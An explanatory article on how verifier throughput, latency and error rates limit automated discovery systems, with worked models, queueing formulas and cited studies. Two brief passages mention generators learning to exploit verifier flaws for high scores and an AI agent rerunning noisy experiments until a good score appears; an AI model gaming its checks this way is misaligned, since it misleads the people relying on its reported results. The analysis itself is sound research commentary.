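# Verifier throughput as the limiting resource in automated discovery

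## Automated discovery loops and the checks inside them

An automated discovery system searches for something new, such as a faster algorithm or a useful molecule, by producing many candidates and keeping the ones that pass a check. Researchers in evolutionary computing have built such systems for decades. In the 2020s, large language models made it cheap to produce plausible programs, proofs and hypotheses in bulk. Checking has changed less. Researchers still have to test a drug candidate in living cells, and a new way of training AI models in a training run. Whether the pace of discovery now depends mainly on checking is an open question, and the answer may differ between mathematics, engineering, laboratory science and research on AI itself.

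Automated discovery runs as a loop, sometimes repeated thousands of times. A generator, usually a language model or a group of AI agents, proposes a candidate, which is an unchecked program, proof, design, hypothesis or research result. A verifier accepts the candidate, rejects it or gives it a score. The system stores the better candidates and returns some of them, with their scores, to the generator for use in its next proposals. In some systems the accepted candidates also become training data, so the generator changes from round to round. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), which models such systems mathematically, describes this version as "generate, verify, accumulate, retrain".

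### One candidate, from proposal to score

A small geometry problem illustrates how the parts work. The task is to place 26 circles of any size inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The problem became a standard test after AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google, raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586 in 2025.

*Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules as inequalities. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)². For 26 circles, that makes 104 edge conditions and 325 overlap conditions, which a laptop can test in well under a second. If every condition holds, the score is the sum of the radii.

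The candidate here is a program that computes a packing. Sharma's *OpenEvolve*, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, shows how one such program changed over a run. The starting version put a large circle in the middle, a ring of eight around it and a ring of sixteen outside that. By generation 10 the program had a central circle of radius 0.1675 with six smaller ones pressed against it. By generation 100 it had replaced the rings with staggered rows of five and six circles. The final version passed the centres and radii to a standard numerical optimizer, with the overlap and edge rules as constraints, instead of setting positions by hand.

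Each of those changes went through the same steps, which *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes for its own system. The software draws a parent program from a database and builds a prompt from the task description, the parent's code and its score. The language model replies with an edit, which consists of a block of old code and the text to replace it. The software applies the edit, runs the resulting child program and tests the packing it produces. A reply scores −0.4 if it contains no edit, −0.3 if the edit changes nothing, −0.2 if the program crashes or runs out of time, and −0.1 if the packing breaks the rules. Any other program gets its real score and goes into the database, where it may become a parent.

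Even in this toy case, checking involves more than testing the inequalities, because the system has to run each program to score it. Wang and colleagues' best program takes about 3 seconds to run, and the one from *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2026) takes about 75. The rules also vary. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while OpenEvolve's tolerates errors of up to one millionth, and Wang and colleagues had to shrink their circles slightly to satisfy the strict version. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by one millionth lowers their sum by 0.000026, about a hundred times the gap between Wang and colleagues' published score and ShinkaEvolve's.

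A pass shows that a packing is valid and gives its sum, which anyone can compare with the record of 2.635983084918 in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*. It does not show that no better packing exists. According to Berthold and colleagues, mathematicians have proved optimality only in trivial cases.

### Throughput, latency, hit rate and errors

Verifier throughput is the number of candidates a system can check per unit of time. Verifier latency is the time from submitting one candidate to getting its verdict. Running more verifiers in parallel raises throughput without changing latency. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) reports this effect for Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language). One worker verified 132 chunks of proof a minute and 32 workers verified 3,181, 24 times as many, while the time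 a worker spent on each attempt did not change. The gain was only eightfold when the time to start each session was included.

Latency matters because later proposals build on earlier verdicts. If an assay takes a month, a hundred laboratories can test a hundred molecules at once, but none can use the results to design a second batch until the month is over. Slow checks can also waste parallel capacity. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports that in tests on Lean, another proof assistant, going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, and going from 64 to 96 added less than 1%. This is consistent with the slowest proofs in each batch holding up the rest.

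The hit rate, written q, is the share of proposed candidates that are truly good. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) gives a rare direct measurement, for a packing of 27 circles. The first solver that the company's AI agent wrote reached the new record in 10% of runs, and later versions raised that to 14%. But the company ran each version only 50 times, so the difference is between five successes and seven, which could easily be due to chance.

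A verifier's false positive rate, α, is the share of bad candidates it accepts, and its false negative rate, β, is the share of good candidates it rejects. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates because good candidates are rare. If one candidate in a hundred is good, a verifier that rejects everything is right 99% of the time but finds nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore cap β and look for the verifier that rejects the most bad candidates within that limit. According to *Scaling Science* (2026), false positives use up the budget for experiments, while false negatives can keep valuable candidates from further testing.

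An exploit is a false positive that scores well through a flaw in the verifier without doing the task. Ordinary false positives occur at random, but once the generator has found an exploit, a loop that rewards high scores will steer it towards exploits.

### From proof checkers to expert judgement

The time for one verdict runs from under a second to years. The ranges below are rough orders of magnitude.

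| Verifier | Time for one verdict | What a pass shows | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Under a second to minutes | The proof follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Test suite | Seconds to hours | The program behaves correctly on the tested cases | Bugs outside those cases |
| Simulation | Seconds to days | The design works in the model | The model departs from reality |
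| Training run | Minutes to months | The change helped at that scale | Noise; the gain vanishes at a larger scale |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to years | The effect appeared under those conditions | Noise, contamination, failure to replicate |
| Expert judgement | Hours to months | An informed reader found no fatal error | Missed errors, disagreement between experts |

More reliable checks are not always slower, and proof checking is both fast and reliable. A proof assistant such as Lean has a small trusted core, the proof kernel, that checks every step. *AXLE* (2026) reports that the median competition-mathematics proof in its test set took less than a second to check. Reloading Lean's mathematical library for every proof roughly doubled the total time, so much of that time was overhead. Most of science has no comparable check. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*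 (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and translating an informal problem into a formal statement can introduce errors.

Further down the table, time starts to limit how many experiments a system can run. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) set an AI agent to improve the training code of a small language model. Every training run lasts exactly five minutes, and the agent keeps a change only if the score improves. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, on one graphics processor. A laboratory group may run fewer than 100 in a year, because cells need time to grow and adding robots doesn't speed that up.

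Designers try to reduce this problem in two ways. An evaluation cascade runs checks in order from least to most resource-intensive, and a candidate must pass each check to reach the next. The packing system's early tests for missing edits and crashes are a simple example. A surrogate verifier is a model that uses few resources to predict the result of a more resource-intensive verifier. For example, a neural network can estimate how strongly a molecule will bind before anyone makes it.

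### Why some tasks are easier to check than to solve

The circle problem is one of many that are hard to solve and easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as the standard case, since filling in the grid takes many attempts while confirming a finished grid takes moments. Other tasks are close to symmetric, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum is about as much work as computing it. For some tasks, checking a solution takes longer than proposing one. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

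People create part of the asymmetry by preparing checks in advance. Reading unfamiliar code for mistakes is slow, but once somebody has written good test cases, each new program takes little effort to check. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. The same tests or answer key can be used to check thousands of candidates.

Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this "verifier's law". Wei lists five properties that make a task learnable, all of which circle packing has: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks true quality, and the check ranks solutions by how good they are. The second and third properties are low latency and high throughput, and the fourth is a low error rate.

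Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because the solved benchmarks come from a pool that was already easy to check. The law is also about what AI can learn to do, not what limits a loop once the AI has learned it. Where checking takes very little time or effort, proposing is probably the hard part. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, likewise describes generation as the main difficulty where checks are exact and need few resources, and verification as the limiting step elsewhere.

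### The claim, and what would count against it

Several groups now say that checking has become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that AI agents make ideas abundant while validation stays slow and costly, and concludes that for much of science "the lab sets the pace". It exempts mathematics and computer science, where checks can run on a computer. But Wang and colleagues report that even in program search the evaluator often becomes the computational bottleneck, because a single evaluation can have a time limit of up to 1,000 seconds.

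Statements like these are hard to test without a definition of "bottleneck". Checking can be called the bottleneck in a discovery system if a small amount of extra money, computing power or staff time would yield more true discoveries over the same period when used for checking than when used to generate more candidates of the same quality. The extra resources could raise the verifier's throughput, lower its latency or reduce its errors. In symbols, the condition is ∂D/∂V > ∂D/∂G, where D is the number of true discoveries per unit of time, and V and G are the resources given to the verifier and the generator. This can be true of one system and not another, and it can stop being true once a laboratory buys enough equipment. High spending on checking does not show that it is the bottleneck, since the next dollar might still produce more discoveries elsewhere.

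When checks are scarce, proposing better candidates, rather than more of them, is especially valuable because each check is then more likely to find something. Lange and colleagues reached their 26-circle result by evaluating about 150 programs, whereas earlier systems had needed thousands. This is good evidence that smarter proposing can replace checks, but it leaves open whether checks were the limit. The results of Berthold and colleagues bear more directly on the claim that checks are the limit. They gave the packing rules to ordinary optimization software and tested the output with AlphaEvolve's own validation code. For 32 circles, they got a sum of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Because the check was the same, the whole gain came from how the candidates were proposed.

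Three kinds of observation would count against the claim in a given field: verifiers sit idle for lack of candidates, adding checking capacity leaves the number of discoveries flat while adding candidates raises it, or a more accurate verifier selects no better candidates. A lack of good hypotheses can also slow discovery, as in a well-known case that Google DeepMind describes. A team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Within two days, an AI agent that had not seen the unpublished result ranked the same explanation first. According to the same account, having this insight at the start would have saved the team years, so they spent part of the decade without the right hypothesis rather than checking it.

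*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the most direct test so far, found evidence against the claim. The study fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance and compared three verifiers, from lax to strict, on factory scheduling and on allocating computing work among vehicles. In each of 100 trials per task, a small language model proposed 20 rules and a random generator proposed another 20. Each verifier filtered the same two pools, and the best surviving rule from each pool was tested once on fresh data. If stricter checking improved discovery, the language model's lead over the random generator should have grown with strictness. In scheduling, the lead showed no significant change (p = 0.11), and in the vehicle task it shrank from 0.102 to 0.062. Merging the two pools before choosing a rule did help in scheduling, though the team had not planned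 that analysis in advance.

This result is careful but narrow. The language model was tiny, with half a billion parameters, and the verifiers differed less than their labels suggest. On a set of mostly random trial rules for the vehicle task, the strictest rejected 36.1% and the laxest 34.8%. The experiment varied how strict the check was, but not how many checks the system could run. A merged pool has forty candidates, so it needs twice as many checks. These took very little computation on a laptop, but getting the same gain in a laboratory would use up part of the budget for experiments.

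## How checking capacity sets the rate of discovery

A small model shows when extra checks lead to more discoveries. Suppose a generator proposes g candidates an hour, and m verifiers each take s hours per check. Together the verifiers can check m/s candidates an hour. A system can't check more candidates than it proposes, so the number it actually checks is the smaller of g and m/s. A share q of those are truly good, and the verifier accepts a share 1 − β of the good ones. The number of true discoveries per hour is then

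D = min(g, m/s) × q(1 − β)

For example, ten verifiers that need half an hour per check can run 20 checks an hour. Suppose the generator proposes 100 candidates an hour, 1% of them are good, and the verifiers wrongly reject 20% of the good ones they check. The system makes 20 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.16 discoveries an hour, or 16 every 100 hours. A generator ten times as fast would still give 16, because the verifiers already receive more candidates than they can check. Doubling the generator's hit rate to 2% would give 32, the same as adding ten more verifiers.

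Using a language model doesn't guarantee that judgement. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on verifier strictness, the best of twenty random proposals beat the best of twenty from the language model about half the time.

### The cost of one discovery

On average, a system has to propose and check 1/(q(1 − β)) candidates to make one true discovery, which is 125 in the example above. If every candidate gets a check, the cost per true discovery is

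(cost of proposing + cost of checking) / (q(1 − β))

*Veritas* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for security flaws in compiled programs. Proposing a possible flaw took about 30 seconds and cost $0.30, while checking it took 276 seconds and cost $1.79. At those speeds, one proposer could keep nine checkers busy. Assuming 5% of candidates led to a true discovery, each discovery would cost $41.80. Making proposals free would lower that to $35.80, while halving the cost of checks would lower it to $23.90. Doubling the hit rate would lower it to $20.90 if proposals cost the same, and would still save money as long as each proposal cost less than $2.39, about eight times the actual figure.

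It therefore makes sense to think longer about each proposal when checks are resource-intensive, and to generate more proposals when they aren't. Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, used a language model to search for codes that let a receiver recover a message after some bits have gone missing. They found that sampling more candidates was a better use of computing power than reasoning longer about each one. Their checks ran on ordinary processor cores, while each copy of the language model needed a high-end graphics processor, so the result fits the formula. They didn't vary the resources used for checking, though, so the result doesn't test the formula.

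Other groups have reached nearly the same expression. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), which studies teams of AI agents that solve mathematics problems, adds the cost of proposing to the cost of all verifier calls, allowing for several checks per problem, and divides the total by the success rate. Avestimehr and colleagues start from a single budget for proposing and checking, and conclude that the discovery rate depends mainly on verifier throughput when checks cost far more than proposals.

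Avestimehr and colleagues also drop the assumption that q stays constant. A system tends to make the easy discoveries early, and repeats don't count, so the hit rate falls. In their model, the number of candidates needed for n discoveries grows in proportion to n^a, where a is greater than 1. With a = 1.5, which they use only as an illustration, doubling the discoveries takes 2.8 times as many candidates, and 2.8 times as many checks if every candidate is checked once.

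The time per check, s, is partly a choice. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for programs that can play many different games. Without adjustment, a single match of shogi (Japanese chess) could take more than ten hours and delay other work. The developers set the computing effort per move and the number of matches so that a round of checks took 25 to 30 minutes but still included enough matches to detect real improvements. Cutting the number of matches further would raise throughput but make the verdicts noisier.

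### Throughput and latency

The formula for D treats candidates as independent of each other, so it leaves out latency. A search that needs 50 successive improvements must wait for at least 50 verdicts in sequence, however many verifiers it has. With the five-minute training runs in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, that takes just over four hours. With a one-month assay, it takes more than four years. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that cell growth, protein folding and enzyme reactions limit how short biological assays can get.

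Parallel verifiers can still reduce the number of rounds, because a system can test a batch of candidates and build on the best one, but the returns diminish quickly. If the candidates' gains follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 10 gains 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 gains 2.5, and the best of 1,000 gains 3.2. Going from 10 verifiers to 1,000 would therefore only roughly halve the number of rounds.

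Some tasks are best searched with many short runs, and others with a few long ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search methods on five tasks and worked out the best way to divide budgets of different sizes into runs. With about 800 proposals, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations on a scheduling task, and with 5 runs of 162 on a task about planning data transfers. If each check took an hour and there were enough verifiers to do the runs in parallel, the scheduling search would finish in 22 hours and the data-transfer search in almost seven days, with nearly the same number of checks. But scores on the scheduling task varied very little, so the preference for short runs there is weak.

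A system can also wait less by checking less often. Suppose it checks its work every k steps and must redo all k if any of them is wrong. Frequent checks add work, but rare checks mean more steps to redo. When errors are uncommon, the total work is lowest when k is roughly the square root of (work per check ÷ error rate), with the work per check measured in steps. If a check takes as much work as four steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is about 20 steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version of this trade-off. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they correctly predicted the best interval for every amount of work per check they tried. Checking less often only helps when most steps are right. If only 1% of candidates are good, a system that skips a check will almost certainly build its next step on a bad one.

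Some waiting comes from poor scheduling, as when a whole batch has to wait for its slowest check. *AGAR* (2026), a program-search system, replaces each candidate as soon as its check ends, so a slow check holds up only one slot. *FlashEvolve* (2026) also separates proposing, checking and updating, giving each its own queue and number of workers, but some candidates then build on outdated results. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) deals with this by discarding any result that is too many versions old.

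### Amdahl's law

When proposing and checking take turns, Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one of them. If checking takes a share c of each cycle and proposing becomes k times as fast, the cycle becomes 1/(c + (1 − c)/k) times as fast. For example, if checking takes 40% of the cycle, making proposing ten times as fast makes the cycle 2.2 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast makes the cycle 2.5 times as fast. After the tenfold improvement, checking takes 87% of the shorter cycle.

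*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to chip design. If writing the circuit description takes 20% of a project, an AI system that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. The 20% is an assumption, and AI may also speed up the other stages. The share also differs between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical disciplines may speed up most at first, because software can check much of their work.

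Checking wasn't the main delay when *TurboEvolve* (2026) compared four program-search systems on the 26-circle packing problem. OpenEvolve took about 30 seconds per program, including 6 seconds for evaluation, so instant checks would have made it at most 1.25 times as fast. In the other three systems, evaluation took 12% to 37% of the time. In ALE-Agent, a programming agent described in *ALE-Bench* (2025), a check takes about 10 seconds, while a language model can take several minutes to reply. The agent asks for 30 candidates at once to keep its evaluator busy.

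When proposing and checking overlap like this, the slower of the two sets the rate, as in the formula for D, so Amdahl's law no longer applies directly. Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts this law with Gustafson's, under which faster tools let people take on more work in the same time. Taking on more work helps less if all the extra projects need the same scarce verifiers.

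### Evaluation cascades

When the verifiers are full, extra proposals can still help if a quick check first picks out the ones most worth checking in full, as in an evaluation cascade. Suppose the quick check uses 1 unit of checking capacity and passes 5% of candidates on to a full check that uses 100. The average per candidate is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units instead of 100, so the same capacity can process about 17 times as many candidates.

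The quick check will also reject some good candidates. If it rejects 30% of them, the system has to process more candidates for each discovery, and the gain falls to about 12 times. The gain is smaller still when we count the resources used to propose candidates. If each proposal takes 5 units, the cascade uses 11 units per candidate instead of 105, and the gain after the 30% loss is just under 7 times.

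If the full check was already at capacity, the cascade also raises the discovery rate. The candidates that reach it are 5% of the total but include 70% of the good ones, so their hit rate is 14 times as high. The same verifiers would produce 14 times as many discoveries per hour, but only if the generator could supply 20 times as many candidates.

*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) reports an AI search for a new consensus protocol, a set of rules that lets several computers agree on shared data. During the search, designs had to pass only performance and recovery tests. The twenty rounds used 68 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Formally specifying and verifying the final protocol took another 710 million, or 91% of the total. Doing this for one design in every round, at 710 million tokens each time, would have taken about 18 times as many tokens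 overall.

Longer cascades save more computation, but their losses add up. *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines* (Woo, Qian and colleagues, 2021) models the screening of molecules in four stages that take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation per molecule. If each of the first three stages passed a tenth of the molecules, the average would be 4 units per molecule instead of 1,000. But if each also lost 10% of the good molecules, 27% would be lost before the final stage. Woo and colleagues set the pass marks for all the stages together, based on how closely the stages' scores agree. This cut computation substantially with almost no loss of accuracy.

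When tests are noisy, researchers must also choose between repeating the first test and sending more candidates to the next. *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control* (2017) tries the possible ways to divide a fixed budget and picks the one expected to yield the most confirmed hits. Losing good candidates matters most when they come from a fixed collection, such as a compound library, because the library contains each compound only once, whereas a language model may propose a similar idea again. With a fixed collection, it makes sense to limit the share of good candidates lost at the start, as Nie and colleagues do with their cap on β.

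### Queues and backlogs

When g exceeds m/s, unchecked candidates pile up. With 100 proposals and 20 checks an hour, the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After a day, 1,920 candidates are waiting, and one joining the back of the queue will wait 96 hours. Little's law, from queueing theory, likewise gives the average wait as the backlog divided by the throughput. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which models institutions that review AI output, notes that a backlog grows without limit if average intake stays above capacity. If demand keeps growing at a steady rate, the institution can control its backlog only by admitting an ever smaller share of it. A discovery system has an easier remedy, since it can pause its generator.

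Queues also form below full capacity if work arrives irregularly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts as a single server. The average wait before a review starts is

average time per task × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + σ²)/2

where ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and σ is the standard deviation of task times divided by their mean. If σ is 1, a team that is busy 80% of the time has an average wait of four task times. At 95% the wait is 19 task times. Running verifiers close to full capacity therefore raises throughput but makes latency much worse.

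Because the formula includes σ, a few very long tasks can increase the average wait even when the average task gets shorter. For example, if a team does every task by hand in exactly one hour and a new task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait is 30 minutes. If AI writes the first drafts, reviewing each one takes 15 minutes, but one in ten comes back later and needs five hours of corrections. The average work per task falls to 45 minutes, yet the average wait rises to about 68 minutes. If 0.95 tasks arrived per hour instead, the AI drafts would cut the average wait from 9.5 hours to 4.6, because the team working by hand would be close to overload.

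Published models differ most in what happens to work that nobody checks. Avestimehr and colleagues' cost formula has no such work, because the system proposes only what it has the capacity to check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queue, tasks wait, although overloaded reviewers also let more drafts through without examining them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) assumes that reviewers judge unchecked papers anyway, using weaker signs of quality. If claims need four times the available checking capacity, only a quarter are properly checked. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes a similar problem inside research teams, where scientists put off checking AI output because a brief answer can take days to investigate.

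The models also differ on how far checking capacity can grow. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat human checking time as the main limit on economic growth, and warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) assumes that software can do part of the checking. In its example, software can handle 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If the number of candidates then doubled, the share checked would fall to 40%, but it would never fall below 20% no matter how many more were added. For discovery systems whose checks run entirely on computers, checking capacity is limited by the supply of computing power.

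### A test for the limiting resource

An operator can find out what limits a system by doubling each resource in turn and comparing the gains. The table shows the resulting true discoveries per 100 hours for the earlier example and for a version with a much slower generator.

| Change | 100 proposals an hour | 15 proposals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 |
| Twice as many proposals | 16 | 16 |
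| Twice as many verifiers | 32 | 12 |
| Twice the hit rate | 32 | 24 |

At 15 proposals an hour, the generator is the limit, but doubling its output raises discoveries by only a third because the verifiers can check only 20 proposals an hour. When the generator's rate is this close to the verifiers' capacity, a 10% increase is a better test than a doubling. The operator should also divide each gain by its cost, since doubling the number of laboratory robots may cost far more than doubling the number of calls to a language model. Halving the time per check needs a separate test because it raises throughput as much as doubling the number of verifiers but also shortens the wait for each verdict. *RSI for Science* proposes that AI systems for science record the cost of every cycle and how efficiently they use their verifiers, which would provide much of the data for these tests.

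Weindel and Heckel ran part of this test in their search for codes. They varied the number of evaluators per language model and measured how many candidates the system processed per hour. The rate was highest with 20 evaluators per model, the most they tried, and they expected further gains from adding more. This suggests that checking was the limit even though each check took little computation. However, they counted candidates rather than discoveries. The balance between generating and checking would also shift for longer codes, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages a check has to consider.

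The doubling test can miss a limit caused by how the verifier scores candidates. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, used more than 760 runs of program-search systems to study whether the generator, the search method, the budget or the verifier was limiting each one. In some systems, the verifier gave every invalid candidate a score of zero, however close it had come to being valid, so the scores couldn't guide the search toward valid candidates. Doubling the number of verifiers would mostly produce more zeros, and the test would wrongly suggest that checking wasn't the problem. The search needs a score that gives partial credit.

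## How errors in checking add up over many candidates

The formula for D counts only true discoveries, so it leaves out the bad candidates that verifiers accept by mistake. In the earlier example, ten verifiers ran 20 checks an hour and made 16 true discoveries in 100 hours. If they also accepted 5% of the bad candidates, 99 bad candidates would also pass, and someone would have to find the 16 good ones among 115 accepted candidates.

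The share of accepted candidates that are truly good is called the precision. Out of N candidates, qN are good, and the verifier accepts a share 1 − β of them. The other (1 − q)N are bad, and it accepts a share α of those. Dividing the good acceptances by all acceptances gives

precision = q(1 − β) / (q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α)

N cancels out, so checking more candidates yields more discoveries but doesn't change the precision. Precision depends mostly on how α compares with q. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and the verifier accepts every good candidate and one bad candidate in 1,000. Out of a million candidates, it accepts 100 good ones and about 1,000 bad ones, so only about 9% of the candidates it accepts are good. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the same verifier would be right 99.95% of the time.

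For only a tenth of acceptances to be wrong, α would have to fall to about 1 in 90,000. If good candidates then became ten times rarer, α would have to fall by another factor of ten. As easy discoveries run out, the verifier has to become more precise just to keep the share of wrong acceptances the same, which Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap.

### Second checks and shared blind spots

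If a second check of the same quality made errors independently of the first, it would pass the 100 good candidates and about one of the 1,000 bad ones, for a precision of 99%. Only 1,100 of the million candidates would reach it, so even if each second check took 100 times as long as a first check, the total checking work would rise by only 11%.

If the second verifier makes the same mistakes as the first, however, the same 1,000 bad candidates pass again and the precision stays at 9%. The precision depends on the second verifier's false positive rate among bad candidates that have already passed the first. If that rate is 10%, the precision is 50%, but if the rate is 50%, the precision is only 17%.

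AI judges are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. More accurate judges may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

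*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how much repeated checking helps. Eight AI judges had assessed answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A single judge, picked at random for each check, accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones. A majority vote over nine such checks accepted 53.4% and 95.5%, so the extra checks did almost nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single check did. With 64 candidates per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

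Using a different model for the second check helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, and reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Part of that difference may come from how many problems each model reports. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. It could not determine whether the judges shared a flaw or the human graders had followed unwritten conventions.

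### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and noise alone can put one candidate's score well above the rest. In the earlier example of parallel search, the best of 100 candidates was really 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 was 3.2 above. If all the candidates are worthless and their scores differ only through noise, the winner scores just as far above average, but its advantage disappears when it is tested again.

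Usually the candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has standard deviation s, the noise has standard deviation e, and both follow bell curves, the real part is on average s²/(s² + e²) of the lead. That average is half the lead if s and e are equal, and a tenth if e is three times s.

Reducing noise in test scores takes more checking capacity. If a program's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 16 test questions has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Using 256 questions reduces this to 3.1 points, but each check takes 16 times as much work. Among 100 such programs with independent errors, the highest score would be about 31 points above average on the short test and 8 points above average on the long one, even though all the programs are equally good.

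Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model proposed four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test set. They also scored versions on 600 separate questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

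The larger test sets also led to larger real gains on a question-sorting task, but not on school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final instructions. Like Chen and colleagues' experiment on verifier strictness, this suggests that better checking doesn't always improve what a search finds, even when it makes the reported results more accurate. Correcting the reported results is comparatively easy: Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An AI agent that reruns a noisy experiment until it gets a good score creates the same bias.

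### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Two studies reached different conclusions about generating many answers and checking each one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On several tasks, coverage kept rising up to 10,000 attempts.

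Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues found that proof checkers and test suites could often do this, but other methods fell far behind. On competition mathematics, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised one model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a model that scores answers chose among the attempts, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

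Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that test suites have a ceiling too. They used two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier. Much more thorough tests by other researchers, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, showed which accepted programs were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

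More attempts make it likelier that some program passes, but they don't make a program that passes any likelier to be correct. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the precision of its accepted programs. For many of the weaker models, that ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. (Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision and differs from α.)

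Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, show that extra attempts can even make things worse. About 58% of the exercises were easy for the model, and it got them right in 87% of attempts. The other 42% were hard, and it got them right in 13%. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply that a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. But if the tests reject the first attempt, the probability that the exercise is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A program accepted on the second attempt is therefore correct only 58% of the time, and one accepted on the third only 42%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it's best to stop after two attempts.

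In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With smaller penalties, it was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The low numbers also depend on penalizing errors, because without a penalty, more attempts bring accuracy closer to the ceiling.

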